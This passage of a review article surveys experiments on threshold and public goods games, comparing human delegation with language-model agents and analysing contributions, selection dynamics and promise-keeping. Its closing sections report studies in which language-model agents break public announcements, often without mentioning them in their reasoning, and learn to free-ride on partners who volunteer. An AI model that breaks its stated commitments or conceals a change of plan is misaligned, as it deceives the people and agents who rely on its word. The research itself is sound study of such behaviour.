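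The larger contributions did not make anyone better off either. At 50 per cent risk, a group of four expects to keep 80 if nobody contributes, and it also keeps 80 if it meets the target exactly. Groups with delegates and three choices contributed about 92 on average in the first game. Even if all of them had succeeded, they would have kept an average of only 68.

### Why contributing more did not mean succeeding more

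Terrucha and colleagues describe the delegates as accurate but imprecise. In the second game, the average pool in groups with three choices and delegates was 79.85, almost exactly on target. But the pools varied widely, and a group that contributes 70 still misses the target even if another group contributes 90. Pools varied much less among groups of people, because they could see how much was missing and adjust.

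A small example shows how programs can go wrong here. Suppose five members of a group of six use a delegate that gives 2 in the first round. After that it gives 4 if the others' total in the previous round was below 10, 2 if it was exactly 10 and nothing if it was higher. The sixth member never gives anything. In the first round, the others' total is 8 for each delegate, so all five give 4 in the second. That raises the total to 16, so they give nothing in the third. They keep alternating between 4 and nothing, which brings the pool to 90 after eight rounds and 110 after ten. Five people playing for themselves would notice after round eight that they were 30 short and could still give up to 40, but the delegates don't take into account how many rounds are left.

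The second response table in the later experiment was meant to make delegates pay attention to the pool, but it allowed only one change of behaviour, at a level fixed in advance, and it did not count rounds either.

A group also loses far more by falling slightly short of the target than by slightly exceeding it. Suppose the pools of many four-player groups follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10. If the average pool is 80, half of the groups fail and a group keeps about 58 on average. If the average pool is 90, only 16 per cent fail and a group keeps about 63 on average. People who cannot correct their delegates should therefore aim above the target. The participants who lowered their average to 80 in the second game gave up a useful margin.

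Terrucha and colleagues suggest several reasons why delegation looked better in the earlier experiment. Coordinating is harder in a group of six, so a program that responds to the whole group may help more. With only three choices, players who want to hold back often give nothing, which may provoke the others. With five choices, they can give 1 instead. A 90 per cent risk may also make people react more emotionally to selfish players, whereas a delegate cannot react emotionally.

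Chance alone may explain this. In the version with three choices, which is the closest to the earlier experiment, the success rates with and without delegates did not differ significantly. The later experiment was also larger and had its own comparison groups, so it deserves more weight.

Delegation seemed to change how people responded to failure. Players whose delegates had failed in the first game raised their contributions in the second, while those whose delegates had succeeded lowered them. Groups that had played for themselves and failed tended to contribute little the second time. Terrucha and colleagues think that people who delegate may see a low contribution as a programming mistake, or may decide more calmly because they do so in advance. However, only seven of the groups without delegates had failed in the first game. At 50 per cent risk, giving up was also no worse for them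 on average than reaching the target.

### When others may consult AI

In these experiments, everyone knew that programs were making the moves. In many real groups, people don't know who is using AI or for what. *Cooperation and Coordination When Others May Use AI* (Atella-Suri and Kube, 2026) reports an experiment at the University of Bonn on how this uncertainty affects people who are not allowed to use AI themselves. The researchers told 81 participants that nobody in their group could use AI, and another 80 that some of the others might. Nobody could make a commitment, and each game lasted one round.

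In the first game, which was linear, four players had 20 tokens each, and each token given to the group returned 0.4 to every member. The second was a weakest-link game, in which players divided 20 hours between a private project and a joint one. Each private hour earned a player 1, and each hour that the least generous member put into the joint project earned every player 1.6.

The weakest-link game resembles a threshold game in which everyone must contribute, although it has no single provision threshold. Nobody can free-ride, because the lowest contribution determines the benefit for everyone. Players instead risk wasting whatever they contribute above that amount.

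| | Nobody may use AI | Others may use AI | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens given in the linear game | 9.53 | 7.39 | 22% |
| Hours given in the weakest-link game | 12.62 | 10.40 | 18% |

Atella-Suri and Kube report differences of 29 and 21 per cent, but they calculate these percentages relative to the lower figure. Both differences are statistically significant, though not by a wide margin.

The researchers had predicted the fall in the linear game because they thought people would expect players with AI to be more calculating. They had predicted a rise in the weakest-link game because a calculating player should see that everyone does best when all four put in 20 hours, and knowing this should make the others more confident. Instead, participants expected lower effort from people who might use AI and felt less close to them.

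Their caution was reasonable, given the advice they might have expected the others to get. Atella-Suri and Kube asked two chatbots for advice on the games 100 times each. In the linear game, ChatGPT 5.3 Instant recommended giving nothing 95 times, while Gemini 3 Fast recommended giving everything 54 times and nothing 43 times. In the weakest-link game, ChatGPT recommended no effort 81 times and Gemini recommended full effort 95 times. Someone who doesn't know which chatbot the others are using can hardly predict what they will do.

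In both conditions, most participants were still willing to contribute more if others did. In the linear game, however, those who might be playing with AI users increased their contributions less when others gave more. Atella-Suri and Kube did not test binding conditional pledges, but these might help such people, who would then not have to guess how the others reached their decisions.

### From people to AI agents

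The trouble with precision comes from the game and from the limits of a fixed program, so it applies to AI agents too. A reinforcement learner that has stopped learning is also a fixed program. It can avoid the mistake only if it accounts for the amount in the pool and the rounds left, and has learned how to act in the situations other people's agents may create. A language-model agent that reads the full history before every move could in principle make up a shortfall in the last rounds, as people do. But its user has committed only to a model, without knowing what it will do.

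The explanations based on anger, betrayal and calm deliberation are about people, and there is no reason to assume they hold for a program. A language model may imitate such reactions because it has learned from human writing, so researchers have to measure whether it does. They also have to measure whether it shares people's reluctance to make a pledge that binds nobody else. A self-interested agent has a good reason to refuse such a pledge in a linear game, but the figure of 36 per cent describes people who were partly willing to take the risk.

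People will also keep choosing which agents play for them. Participants in the earlier delegation experiment mostly picked cooperative programs and mostly wanted to keep control. If users can overrule an agent mid-game, they can add contributions when the group is about to fall just short of the threshold, but they can also stop contributing as soon as someone disappoints them. Choosing an agent then no longer commits them to its strategy.

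## Language-model agents playing without any commitment device

Huynh and colleagues had language-model agents play 3,950 collective-risk games to test whether they adapt to the risk and to one another. The games followed the rules of the original human experiment, in which six players start with 40 units each and try to reach a shared target of 120 units after ten rounds. The agents ran on five commercial models: Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, Alibaba's Qwen3-235B and xAI's Grok 4.20. The last two ran without a reasoning mode. The agents could not send messages or make binding commitments.

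### The same share at every risk

Each model first played against copies of itself, ten times at each of 11 levels of risk from 0 to 100 per cent. A group does best when each member gives nothing at risks below 50 per cent and exactly 20 units at risks above it. Four of the models gave close to 20 units at every risk above zero, and their average contributions below and above 50 per cent risk differed by at most 0.2 units. Grok 4.20 gave far more. People playing by the same rules reach the target much more often when the risk is high.

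| Model | Average given at zero risk | Players who gave 2 in every round | Groups that reached the target | Share of the best possible payoff lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20.9 | 17% | 98% | 26% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 20.0 | 99.7% | 100% | 21% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.0 | 72% | 70% | 25% |
| Qwen3-235B | 18.0 | 4% | 2% | 57% |
| Grok 4.20 | 37.4 | 2% | 100% | 80% |

A very cautious player might also give 20 at every risk above zero. If its satisfaction grew with the logarithm of its money, for example, it would take a certain 20 over any gamble that could leave it with nothing. Huynh and colleagues calculate that somewhat less caution would be enough at 10 per cent risk. But neither caution nor concern for the others can explain contributions at zero risk, where a player is certain to keep 40 if it gives nothing and 20 if it contributes, and contributing helps nobody.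 Four of the five models contributed anyway. The fifth, GPT-5.6 Luna, gave nothing at zero risk but its usual share at 10 per cent, so it reacted to whether there was a risk and not to its size.

Success rates are a poor measure of how well the groups did. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite and Grok 4.20 both reached the target in every game, but Grok's players kept only about 5 of their 40 units because they went on contributing after the target was met. Gemini's entire loss came from low-risk games, where reaching the target was not worth the contributions.

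Qwen3-235B typically gave 2 for nine rounds and then nothing in the tenth, which left its groups just short of the threshold. Every one of these groups would have reached it if the players had repeated their previous contribution in the last round. A player that stops after nine rounds has 22 left. With a 90 per cent risk of losing that, its expected payoff is 2.2, compared with 4 if nobody had ever contributed and 20 if everyone had made one more contribution.

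### Rewording the prompt and stating a goal

The standard prompt mentions the equal split twice, stating that the target is an average of 2 per player per round and that giving 2 every round leaves a player with 20. Huynh and colleagues deleted both phrases to see whether they were producing the contributions. No model gave less without them. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite still gave exactly 2 per round, which an agent can work out from the target. Removing the phrases raised Qwen3-235B's contributions from 18.4 units to 34.7 and Grok 4.20's from 35.1 to the full 40. Qwen's groups now reached the target but earned less than when they had failed, because they contributed far more than it required.

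Replacing words such as "disaster" and "climate account" with neutral ones did not remove the contributions at zero risk either. They fell when an opening paragraph told the agent that only its own final cash payoff mattered. The table shows average contributions, all with neutral wording.

| Model | No goal, zero risk | Own payoff as goal, zero risk | Own payoff as goal, 10% risk | Own payoff as goal, 90% risk |
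|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 18.0 | 0.3 | 19.8 | 20.2 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 19.9 | 1.4 | 20.2 | 20.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.4 | 0.2 | 7.7 | 20.1 |
| Qwen3-235B | 18.1 | 4.8 | 6.4 | 10.1 |
| Grok 4.20 | 39.8 | 36.7 | 36.7 | 38.7 |

With this goal, only GPT-5.6 Luna came close to what a self-interested player should do, giving little at low risk and the full share at high risk. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite stopped contributing at zero risk but still contributed in full at 10 per cent. Huynh and colleagues tried only one phrasing of the goal and never told agents to maximize the group's payoff, so the change could come from having any explicit goal or from having a selfish one.

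They also asked agents, in separate calls that did not affect the game, which plan earns more on average: giving 2 every round and reaching the target, or giving nothing and missing it. Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite and GPT-5.6 Luna mostly answered correctly and changed their answer as the risk changed, but their contributions in the game hardly changed.

The agents answering these questions had the standard prompt, which gave them no goal, so the result is not necessarily a failure to act on knowledge. A model that knows which plan earns more has no obvious reason to choose it unless it has been told to earn as much as it can. Huynh and colleagues suggest that a model may calculate when asked a question but fall back on a default when asked to act. Putting the same questions to agents with a stated goal would help to separate these explanations.

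### Partners who follow a fixed rule

Huynh and colleagues tested whether agents adapt to others by placing one model with five scripted partners. The partners always gave 0, always gave 2, always gave 4, or copied the group's average. The group cannot reach the target if the partners give 0, and the partners reach it without the model's help if they give 4, so the model should give nothing in either case. With the other two types, it should give nothing at low risk and 20 in total at high risk.

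The models played the best possible strategy in 186 of 1,000 games, and in all 186 that strategy was to give 20. Giving nothing was the only optimal strategy in 700 games, and no model followed it in any of them. This is a strict standard, because an agent that does not know its partners are scripted may reasonably contribute for a few rounds to see what they do.

A fairer measure is how much the agent contributes after the outcome is certain, when no belief about its partners can justify giving more. Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite and GPT-5.6 Luna almost stopped contributing by then, wasting at most 1.1 units per game. Qwen3-235B wasted about 12 units beside partners who gave nothing and 8 beside partners who gave 4. Grok 4.20 wasted about 11 and 16 units in the same two conditions. Some of this waste may be due to arithmetic errors, since the prompt did not show the total in the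 pool.

For all the models except Grok 4.20, partner type explained between 69 and 92 per cent of the variation in contributions across the three fixed-amount scripts. Risk, including its interaction with partner type, explained at most 5 per cent, compared with half for a player that always responded optimally. These agents therefore react to their partners but mostly not to how much is at stake.

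### One missing payment

If six players each give exactly 2 units per round, they have 108 units after nine rounds and need all six payments in the last round to reach the target of 120. Huynh and colleagues looked at mixed groups that were exactly 12 units short before the last round. In these groups, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite skipped its final payment in 0.1 per cent of cases and Qwen3-235B in 92 per cent.

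Groups of six Gemini agents always met the target, but when a Qwen agent replaced one of them, only 11 of 30 groups did. Some of these groups had probably collected more than 108 units before the last round. If every pool had stood at exactly 108, fewer groups would have succeeded, because the Qwen agent skipped its last payment 92 per cent of the time. At 90 per cent risk, a skipped payment that makes the group miss the target saves the Qwen agent 2 units but reduces what it expects to keep from 20 to 2.2. Each of the other five agents can then expect to keep 2 instead of 20.

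Qwen3-235B skipped its last payment about as often when the group needed it as when the others had already covered the target. The skipping therefore depended on the round number rather than on how much was in the pool, so it cannot be a clever attempt to free-ride. GPT-5.6 Luna also skipped last payments, but mostly when the group could reach the target without them.

Groups of Claude Haiku 4.5 or Grok 4.20 still succeeded with a Qwen partner because they were already contributing more than their share. A single Grok agent also helped five Qwen agents succeed in most games, to its own detriment. Overcontributing looks purely wasteful in self-play, but it protects the group when a partner is unreliable.

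Suppose the risk is 90 per cent and one of the five Gemini agents could give 2 extra as insurance against the partner skipping its payment. Giving the extra 2 leaves the agent with 18 for certain. Without it, the agent keeps 20 if the partner pays and expects 2 if the partner skips. The extra payment is worthwhile if the chance of a skip is above one in nine. But one extra payment protects everyone, so each of the five would prefer another to make it, and the original free-riding problem returns on a smaller scale.

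Other agents did rely on generous partners. In a group with five Grok agents, GPT-5.6 Luna contributed only 10.5 units in total. It contributed less from the start, while Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite and Claude Haiku 4.5 stopped contributing once the pool was full.

The failures in mixed groups are a good case for a binding commitment. Huynh and colleagues took the 323 failed mixed games with Qwen3-235B and changed only the model's zero contributions in the last round, raising each to 2. The groups would then have met the target in 92 per cent of these games. This is a recalculation of past games, and agents that knew about such a commitment might have contributed less in earlier rounds. Still, the commitment would have needed to cover only one more contribution like the nine the model had already made.

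### Which model spreads depends on who it is compared with

If the people who deploy agents copy whichever model earns most, the mix of models will change over time. Huynh and colleagues simulated this with the copying rule that Han and colleagues used for commitments, but took the payoffs from games the models had played. They compared a population of six agents, all in one group, with a population of 30 agents playing in random groups of six.

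Since the lowest contributor in a group always earns the most on average, copying within a single group can favour the agent that made the group fail. At 90 per cent risk, the Qwen agent that skipped its last contribution has an expected payoff of 2.2, compared with 2 for each of its five partners, so copying favours the Qwen agent. In the population of six, selection gave Qwen3-235B the most weight. At 90 per cent risk, groups drawn with the selected weights reached the target in 47 per cent of games, compared with 76 per cent if all five models had been equally likely.

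In the population of 30, selection favoured Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite at 50 and 90 per cent risk. To see why, suppose the population has 29 Gemini agents and one Qwen agent, the risk is 90 per cent, and any group containing the Qwen agent fails.

- The Qwen agent is always in a failing group and expects 2.2.
- A Gemini agent shares a group with it about 17 per cent of the time. It expects 2 in those groups and 20 in all the others, or about 16.9 overall.

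The Qwen agent still does slightly better than the partners it harms, but most Gemini agents are in other groups and do far better. Even with only seven agents in the population, the same calculation gives a Gemini agent a payoff of about 5, compared with 2.2 for the Qwen agent. This fits the simulations, in which Gemini gained the advantage when the population reached seven or eight agents.

In the opposite case, a lone Gemini agent among Qwen agents has an expected payoff of 2, compared with 2.2 for the Qwen agents. With such a small gap, the copying rule makes the probability of imitation close to one half. A population can therefore drift away from Qwen3-235B by chance, but rarely from Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite.

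At 10 per cent risk, Qwen3-235B came out ahead in both populations because failure reduces expected payoffs so little. In the same example, the Qwen agent's expected payoff would be 19.8 and a Gemini agent's about 19.7, both far below the 36 for each agent if nobody contributed.

These rankings held with stronger selection and larger populations, but not with weak selection or when the researchers removed one of the candidate models. More generally, a company that replaces the lowest earner within each team of agents will tend to keep agents that contribute too little. Comparing earnings across many teams can avoid this when failure greatly reduces a team's earnings.

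### Strategies written in advance for groups of up to 256

Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, reach a more pessimistic conclusion about selection. They had a model write a strategy in plain language and then turn it into a program, rather than asking the model for every move, which made it practical to test groups of up to 256 agents. For each game, Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini each wrote 512 strategies with a selfish instruction and 512 with a collective one.

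The threshold game lasts 20 rounds, with a new threshold in each. If at least half the group contributes, everyone gets a payoff of 2, and those who did not contribute get 1 more. Players see only how many contributed in the previous round. Like the delegates in the human experiments, each program commits its owner to a strategy that nobody else can read.

Groups did best when roughly half their members had collective strategies. Groups with more such members contributed more than they needed to, since contributions from more than half the group add no benefit. Welfare fell when fewer members had collective strategies, and it fell faster in larger groups.

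Willis and colleagues then simulated 512 users who copied the model and instruction of users whose agents earned more. The table shows average welfare after 2,000 generations, on a scale from 0 (the worst outcome the game allows) to 100 (the best).

| Group size | Users with collective strategies, threshold game | Welfare, threshold game | Welfare, linear game |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 18% | 57 | 65 |
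| 64 | 9% | 23 | 4 |

The threshold game seems to hold up better than the linear one in groups of 64 only because of the scoring scale. The bottom of the scale is the worst possible outcome, which is that nobody contributes in the linear game but that the group falls one contributor short in the threshold game. A group of 64 in which nobody contributes therefore scores 24 in the threshold game, and the agents did no better than that. In groups of four, they did better than the 14 that universal free-riding would score.

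In the two selection studies, cooperation rose when Huynh and colleagues enlarged the population and kept the groups at six, but collapsed when Willis and colleagues enlarged the groups and kept the population at 512. These results need not conflict, because adding groups makes a free-rider's victims a smaller part of the population, while enlarging groups makes each agent less likely to be pivotal. In the game of Willis and colleagues, a contribution costs 1 and gains 2 if it is pivotal, so an agent needs at least a 50 per cent chance of being pivotal. If 64 agents contribute at random, that chance never exceeds about 10 per cent.

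The instructions matter too. Half of the available strategies came from models the researchers had told to be selfish, whereas the selection study with six-player groups used a prompt that gave no goal. The collapse in large groups is what happens when users can choose selfish agents and see that those agents do better.

### Games that pay nothing until the group crosses the threshold

*The Curse of Rationality in Dynamic Public Goods Games* compares two small models in a game where a project earns nothing for several rounds and then pays off for the remaining rounds. Groups of Qwen2.5-7B drifted into free-riding and stalled before the project paid anything, while groups of Llama3-8B reached the point where it paid. The paper attributes this to Qwen's stronger reasoning. The comparison cannot isolate the effect of reasoning, because the models come from different companies and differ in many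 other ways.

Mixed groups were more likely than uniform ones to escape the deadlock. Mixing seemed to have the opposite effect on the Gemini groups with one Qwen partner, because a group that already lands exactly on its target can only do worse with a newcomer, while a stalled group has little to lose and may gain a generous member. Adding Grok 4.20 to groups of Qwen3-235B fits the same pattern.

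Qwen2.5-7B does not stall in every such game. In *Steering Emergent Behavior in Multi-Agent LLM Systems via Information Networks*, Ilami and Heydari (2026) had ten copies of the model play for 20 rounds. Each could give up to 20 tokens a round to a project that paid nothing until total contributions reached 800. After that, it paid every agent 40 tokens in each remaining round. The prompt did not include the threshold, but after each round the agents learned how many more tokens were needed. They therefore did not face the lasting uncertainty about the threshold that undermines cooperation in climate experiments.

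The researchers varied how many of the others' past contributions each agent could see. They measured welfare as the group's total payoff, with each round counting 5 per cent less than the one before.

| Observation links, out of 90 | Welfare |
|---|---|
| 0 | 3,628 |
| 40 | 3,057 |
| 70 | 3,572 |
| 90 | 2,793 |

If agents receive 20 new tokens each round, as the prompt implies, a group that never contributed would score about 2,570, and a group that gave everything for four rounds and then stopped would score about 5,500. Groups whose members could not observe one another scored a little over a third of the way from 2,570 to 5,500, which is possible only if many of them unlocked the project. Groups whose members could all observe one another scored less than a tenth of the way up that range.

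Ilami and Heydari explain this by imitation. An agent that sees others giving little gives less itself, although seeing contributions can also help a group reach the threshold. They think the second effect outweighs the first in a narrow range around 70 links. Results varied most between runs in this middle range, and each condition had only 12 runs, so the dip and recovery are much less certain than the overall decline.

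Their other games support the idea that free-riding is what spreads. In a linear game with the same agents, welfare fell from 9,299 with no links to 5,514 with all of them. In a stag hunt, each agent gains from cooperating if and only if all ten do, so there is no free-riding to imitate. The links made no significant difference in that game.

The agents also already knew the size of the shortfall, the fact they most needed to coordinate. The links added only how much individual agents had contributed. This suggests that a group of such agents might do best if they see the total but not individual contributions, at least when they cannot punish or exclude anyone. However, the evidence comes from a single small model, and agents that respond to others' low contributions by contributing more could benefit from seeing them.

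The arrangement of links also mattered. With 40 links, agents did worst in the threshold game when the network had two tight clusters joined by a narrow connection. Ilami and Heydari suspect that free-riding took hold within each cluster, where agents saw little else. Clusters protected cooperators in Flores and Han's grid simulations, but agents there copied whoever earned more, whereas the language models were shown only actions, not payoffs.

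### When reasoning reduces cooperation

The evidence that models trained to reason at length contribute less is better for linear games. In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) had seven copies of a model play 15 rounds with 20 tokens each per round. Four conventional models gave between 13.7 and 18.7 tokens on average. Five reasoning models or settings gave between 5.4 and 12.6, with OpenAI's o1-mini giving the least.

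In each round of this public goods game, every agent chose between two groups, and in one of them members could reward or punish each other afterwards. Joining that group exposed an agent to punishment but did not bind it to contribute. If all seven agents joined it, an agent that contributed nothing would save about 15 tokens but lose 18 if each of the other six assigned it a single punishment token. Llama-3.3-70B chose the group with sanctions almost every time, and o1-mini chose it in only 28 per cent of cases. Part of the gap between models therefore comes from how willing they were to join a group where they could be punished.

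More reasoning also did not always mean less cooperation. OpenAI's o3-mini contributed 9.3, 11.1 and 12.6 tokens at low, medium and high reasoning effort. The high-effort figure comes from a single run, as does the figure for o1-preview. In its high-effort run, o3-mini earned 37 tokens per round, less than the 40 that Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues give for universal free-riding. Punishment probably explains the low earnings, because each token an agent spends on it destroys three of another agent's.

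The structure of the game explains much of why these results seem to conflict with the steady contributions in the collective-risk game. In a linear game, a self-interested agent that calculates correctly gives nothing. In the collective-risk game at high risk, the same agent gives its share if it expects the others to give theirs. GPT-5.6 Luna behaved this way when prompted to pursue its own payoff, giving 7.7 units at 10 per cent risk and 20.1 at 90 per cent. Better calculation should therefore lower contributions in linear games and low-risk threshold games, but not necessarily in high-risk threshold games. No study covered here has tested this by running the same model with and without reasoning in both kinds of game.

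The difference between the games does not explain everything. At low and medium effort, o3-mini mostly contributed about 10 of its 20 tokens whatever happened. In the collective-risk game, the equal share of 20 is also half of a player's tokens, and 2 is the middle of the three allowed moves. An agent that contributes its fair share therefore looks the same as one that gives half or picks the middle option. A target of 60 or 180 would distinguish these behaviors. If agents habitually give half, groups would overshoot 60 and miss 180, and their success at 120 would be partly luck.

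Training can change agents' contribution habits within a few dozen steps. *Avalon-M1* reports that agents opened a public goods game generously at every stage of training, but that their contributions fell more sharply over the game as training went on. Nobody contributed in the final round in 23 per cent of runs at step 100, and in 71 per cent from step 150 onwards. Qwen3-235B also stopped contributing in the last round, but with quite different consequences. When an agent stops at the end of a linear game, it saves its own contribution and the group loses only what that contribution would have earned, whereas in a threshold game the group can lose everything it has paid for.

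The same model also became worse at a stag hunt in which at least six of eight agents had to choose the stag, while the alternative paid a guaranteed 4 tokens. The share choosing the stag fell from 98 to 56 per cent over training. The agents wrote more before deciding, about 1,100 words instead of 700, and nearly all of them came to mention the safety of the guaranteed payoff. Fear of relying on others grew, but selfish language did not become more common. Longer reasoning can increase this fear even when agents have nothing to gain from free-riding.

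By the end of training, groups still succeeded in about half of the rounds. If eight agents each chose the stag independently 56 per cent of the time, they would succeed in only about 24 per cent of rounds. The agents' choices must therefore have clustered, with some groups mostly choosing the stag and others mostly abandoning it, as one would expect near a tipping point. After a failed round, one agent reasoned that six were unlikely to choose the stag when only four had done so before. A pledge that took effect only once six agents had signed would remove this worry.

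## Promises by language-model agents that nothing enforces

A binding pledge needs an enforcement mechanism, but agents can make nonbinding promises whenever they can send messages. Economists call such messages cheap talk because they bind nobody and sending them doesn't reduce the sender's payoff. In a threshold game, the value of cheap talk depends largely on how many agents promise to contribute.

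### How many promises make a promise worth keeping

In the earlier five-agent example, the group needs three contributors, contributing costs 3, and success gives each agent 10. Suppose exactly three agents promise to contribute. Each is pivotal, so if the other two keep their promises, the third gets 7 by keeping its promise and 0 by breaking it. If four agents promise and three of them keep their promises, the group succeeds whatever the fourth does, so the fourth gets 10 by breaking its promise and 7 by keeping it. In a linear game, an agent gains by breaking its promise to contribute no matter how many agents promise.

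A fourth promise does not make cooperation collapse, because an agent no longer benefits from breaking its promise once others are likely to break theirs too. The table shows the best symmetric equilibrium among the agents that promised, assuming the others do not contribute.

| Agents that promise | Payoff for keeping, if the others keep | Payoff for breaking, if the others keep | How often each keeps its promise | Probability of success | Expected welfare |
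|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | −3 | 0 | Never | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 7 | 0 | Always | 1 | 41 |
| 4 | 7 | 10 | 87% | 0.91 | 35.2 |
| 5 | 7 | 10 | 66% | 0.78 | 29.3 |

Promises help by separating the agents who will contribute from those who won't, so three promises are better than five. When all five agents promise, the promises don't show who will contribute, and the agents face the same problem as in the original game.

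Agents also have to believe the promises. When three agents have promised, it is worthwhile for one to keep its promise only if there is at least a 30 per cent chance that both of the others will keep theirs, or about 55 per cent for each. It is still an equilibrium for every agent to ignore the messages and free-ride. *Observations on Cooperation* (2020) notes more generally that a limited set of costless signals has little effect on which outcomes are possible in equilibrium, because agents can send signals at random and then play as they would have without them.

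If the five agents promise simultaneously, each would again prefer to let others make the promises. Assuming they then behave as in the table, each promises with probability 0.67, the group succeeds with probability 0.74, and expected welfare is 29.1. This is lower than the 31.8 under the binding three-signature pledge and slightly lower than the 29.3 in the better mixed equilibrium without communication. Simultaneous promises therefore mainly help a group that would otherwise contribute nothing.

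Agents do much better when they promise in turn, just as they do when they contribute in turn. The first two agents can stay silent, and the last three then promise and keep their promises, so the group gets the full 41 without enforcement.

### When nobody gains by breaking a promise

Cheap talk should work best when agents cannot free-ride. Madmoun and Lahlou (2025), in *Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents*, tested this with four different models in a stag hunt. An agent that hunted the stag got 10 if all four did and nothing otherwise, while an agent that hunted a hare got 3 regardless. Letting each agent broadcast one word before choosing raised the cooperation rate from 0 to 96.7 per cent.

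Part of this effect may come from the instructions. The prompt for choosing the word told agents to send a message that would help them coordinate, and agents in the silent condition got no such hint.

In a linear game with punishment, Madmoun and Lahlou found that talk raised contributions from 48 to 71 per cent but reduced the average payoff from 184 to 128 tokens. They explain that agents who signalled cooperation became targets for exploitation and punishment. When they raised the multiplier on contributions from 1.6 to 4, talk brought contributions to 100 per cent. With four players, each token then returned its full value to the agent that gave it, so contributing no longer reduced that agent's payoff.

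People respond to incentives in a similar way. In the experiments in *Testing Models of Strategic Uncertainty* (2021), chatting before a repeated game raised cooperation from near zero to almost complete, but it failed to do so when cooperation was only barely an equilibrium.

### Promises that the experimenters assigned

In *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested how often nine models break public promises in six one-shot games with three to five players. The researchers told each model what it and the other players had publicly announced, though the model had not made its own announcement and no other agents played. They instructed the model to maximize its own payoff and asked for its actual choice with brief reasoning. They tested every possible combination of announcements and used the most common of five answers to each.

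The models did not do what they had announced in 56.6 per cent of scenarios, ranging from 29 per cent for Qwen3-30B to 68 per cent for Gemini 3 Flash. These rates depend heavily on the range of announcements. In the linear public goods game, for example, a model could have announced any contribution from 0 to 5. A model that always gave nothing would break five of the six possible promises, or 83 per cent, which is the share GPT-5 broke.

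The six games differ in whether they have a threshold:

- In the volunteer's dilemma, a volunteer gets 0. The others get 1 each if somebody volunteers and −5 each if nobody does.
- In the fishing game, each player catches up to 5 fish, but everyone gets nothing if the total exceeds three per player.
- In the El Farol bar game, going out pays only if fewer than half of the players go.
- In the weakest-link game, the lowest effort determines everyone's reward.
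- In the diner's dilemma, players split a restaurant bill equally, so each is tempted to order the expensive dish.
- The public goods game is linear.

The volunteer's dilemma is a threshold public goods game that needs only one contributor. The fishing game is effectively a one-round collective-risk game in which failure means certain loss. Each player starts with five fish, and the group must leave at least two per player in the lake.

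The next table gives averages across the nine models for groups of five. The last three columns sort the broken promises by their effect, assuming everyone else does what they announced.

| Game | Promises broken | Agent gained, group unharmed | Agent gained, group harmed | Agent did not gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volunteer's dilemma | 41% | 39% | 0% | 2% |
| Fishing | 69% | 36% | 0% | 33% |
| El Farol bar | 67% | 48% | 0% | 19% |
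| Weakest link | 60% | 57% | 0% | 2% |
| Diner's dilemma | 52% | 0% | 41% | 11% |
| Linear public goods | 54% | 0% | 54% | 0% |

In the two threshold public goods games, no profitable breach harmed the group by this measure. For example, if two agents have announced that they will volunteer, one can withdraw and gain 1 while the other still volunteers, but if both withdraw, everyone gets −5. Similarly, if five fishermen each announce a catch of 2, any one of them can safely take 5, but the lake collapses if all five do. This is the problem of the fourth promise, and an experiment with only one real player cannot detect it.

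Many of the unprofitable breaches in the fishing game were probably harmless. Shi and colleagues count a breach as sabotage if neither the agent nor the group gains, so their count includes breaches that change nothing. In 24 per cent of the five-player scenarios, the other players had already announced enough fishing to destroy the lake whatever the agent did.

On average, the models took 73 per cent of their opportunities to gain without harming the group, but only 38 per cent of their opportunities to gain by harming it. This difference makes them look more restrained than they were, because in the weakest-link game an agent that could gain by harming the group could usually gain more without harming it. When models in groups of five could gain only by harming the group, they harmed it in 82 per cent of cases in the diner's dilemma and 65 per cent in the public goods game.

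### What the models wrote when they broke a promise

Shi and colleagues had another model, GPT-5.1, grade the written reasoning behind 20,428 broken promises.

| Reasoning | Share of broken promises |
|---|---|
| Did not mention the announcement | 50% |
| Mentioned it without acknowledging a change | 4% |
| Acknowledged a change in neutral terms, such as "reconsidering" | 30% |
| Described a breach openly or reasoned strategically about promises | 16% |

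They conclude that most models break promises without expressing awareness that they are doing so. If this refers to the first two rows of the table, the counts support the conclusion for only four of the nine models. GPT-5-mini left out the announcement in 83 per cent of its breaches, compared with 19 per cent for Qwen3-235B.

A model may have noticed the announcement without mentioning it, because the announcement had just appeared in the prompt and the model was told to reason only briefly. A model told to maximize its payoff may also have given little weight to a promise it never made.

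### Promises that the models made themselves

In a follow-up experiment reported in *When Agents Lie*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) let models write their own announcements. Groups of five played the same six games for ten rounds. In each round, every agent wrote a private plan, the agents made public announcements one after another, and then each chose an action. The models were GPT-5.2, Llama-4-Maverick and Claude Opus 4.6.

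In the games with the most broken promises, more than 90 per cent of the breaches already appeared in the private plans, but in the volunteer's dilemma only 4.5 per cent of GPT-5.2's breaches did. One would expect this in a threshold game, where an agent may sincerely plan to volunteer and then withdraw after hearing others promise to do so. GPT-5.2 broke 10 per cent of its promises in the first round and between 33 and 38 per cent by the fifth. Shi and colleagues suggest that it learned to free-ride on agents that had shown they were willing to volunteer.

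Whether agents kept their promises had little to do with whether they cooperated. In the diner's dilemma, each player gets 3 if all order the cheap dish and 2 if all order the expensive one. Groups of Llama agents usually announced the expensive dish and ordered the cheap one, breaking 98 per cent of their promises and earning 2.99 each. Groups of GPT-5.2 agents broke 97 per cent of theirs by ordering the expensive dish, and earned 2 each.

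When one Claude agent played with four GPT-5.2 agents, agents of both models at first mostly announced the cheap dish but ordered the expensive one. By the fourth round, they were announcing the expensive dish and ordering it. They had stopped breaking promises and trusted each other more, but each still earned only 2.

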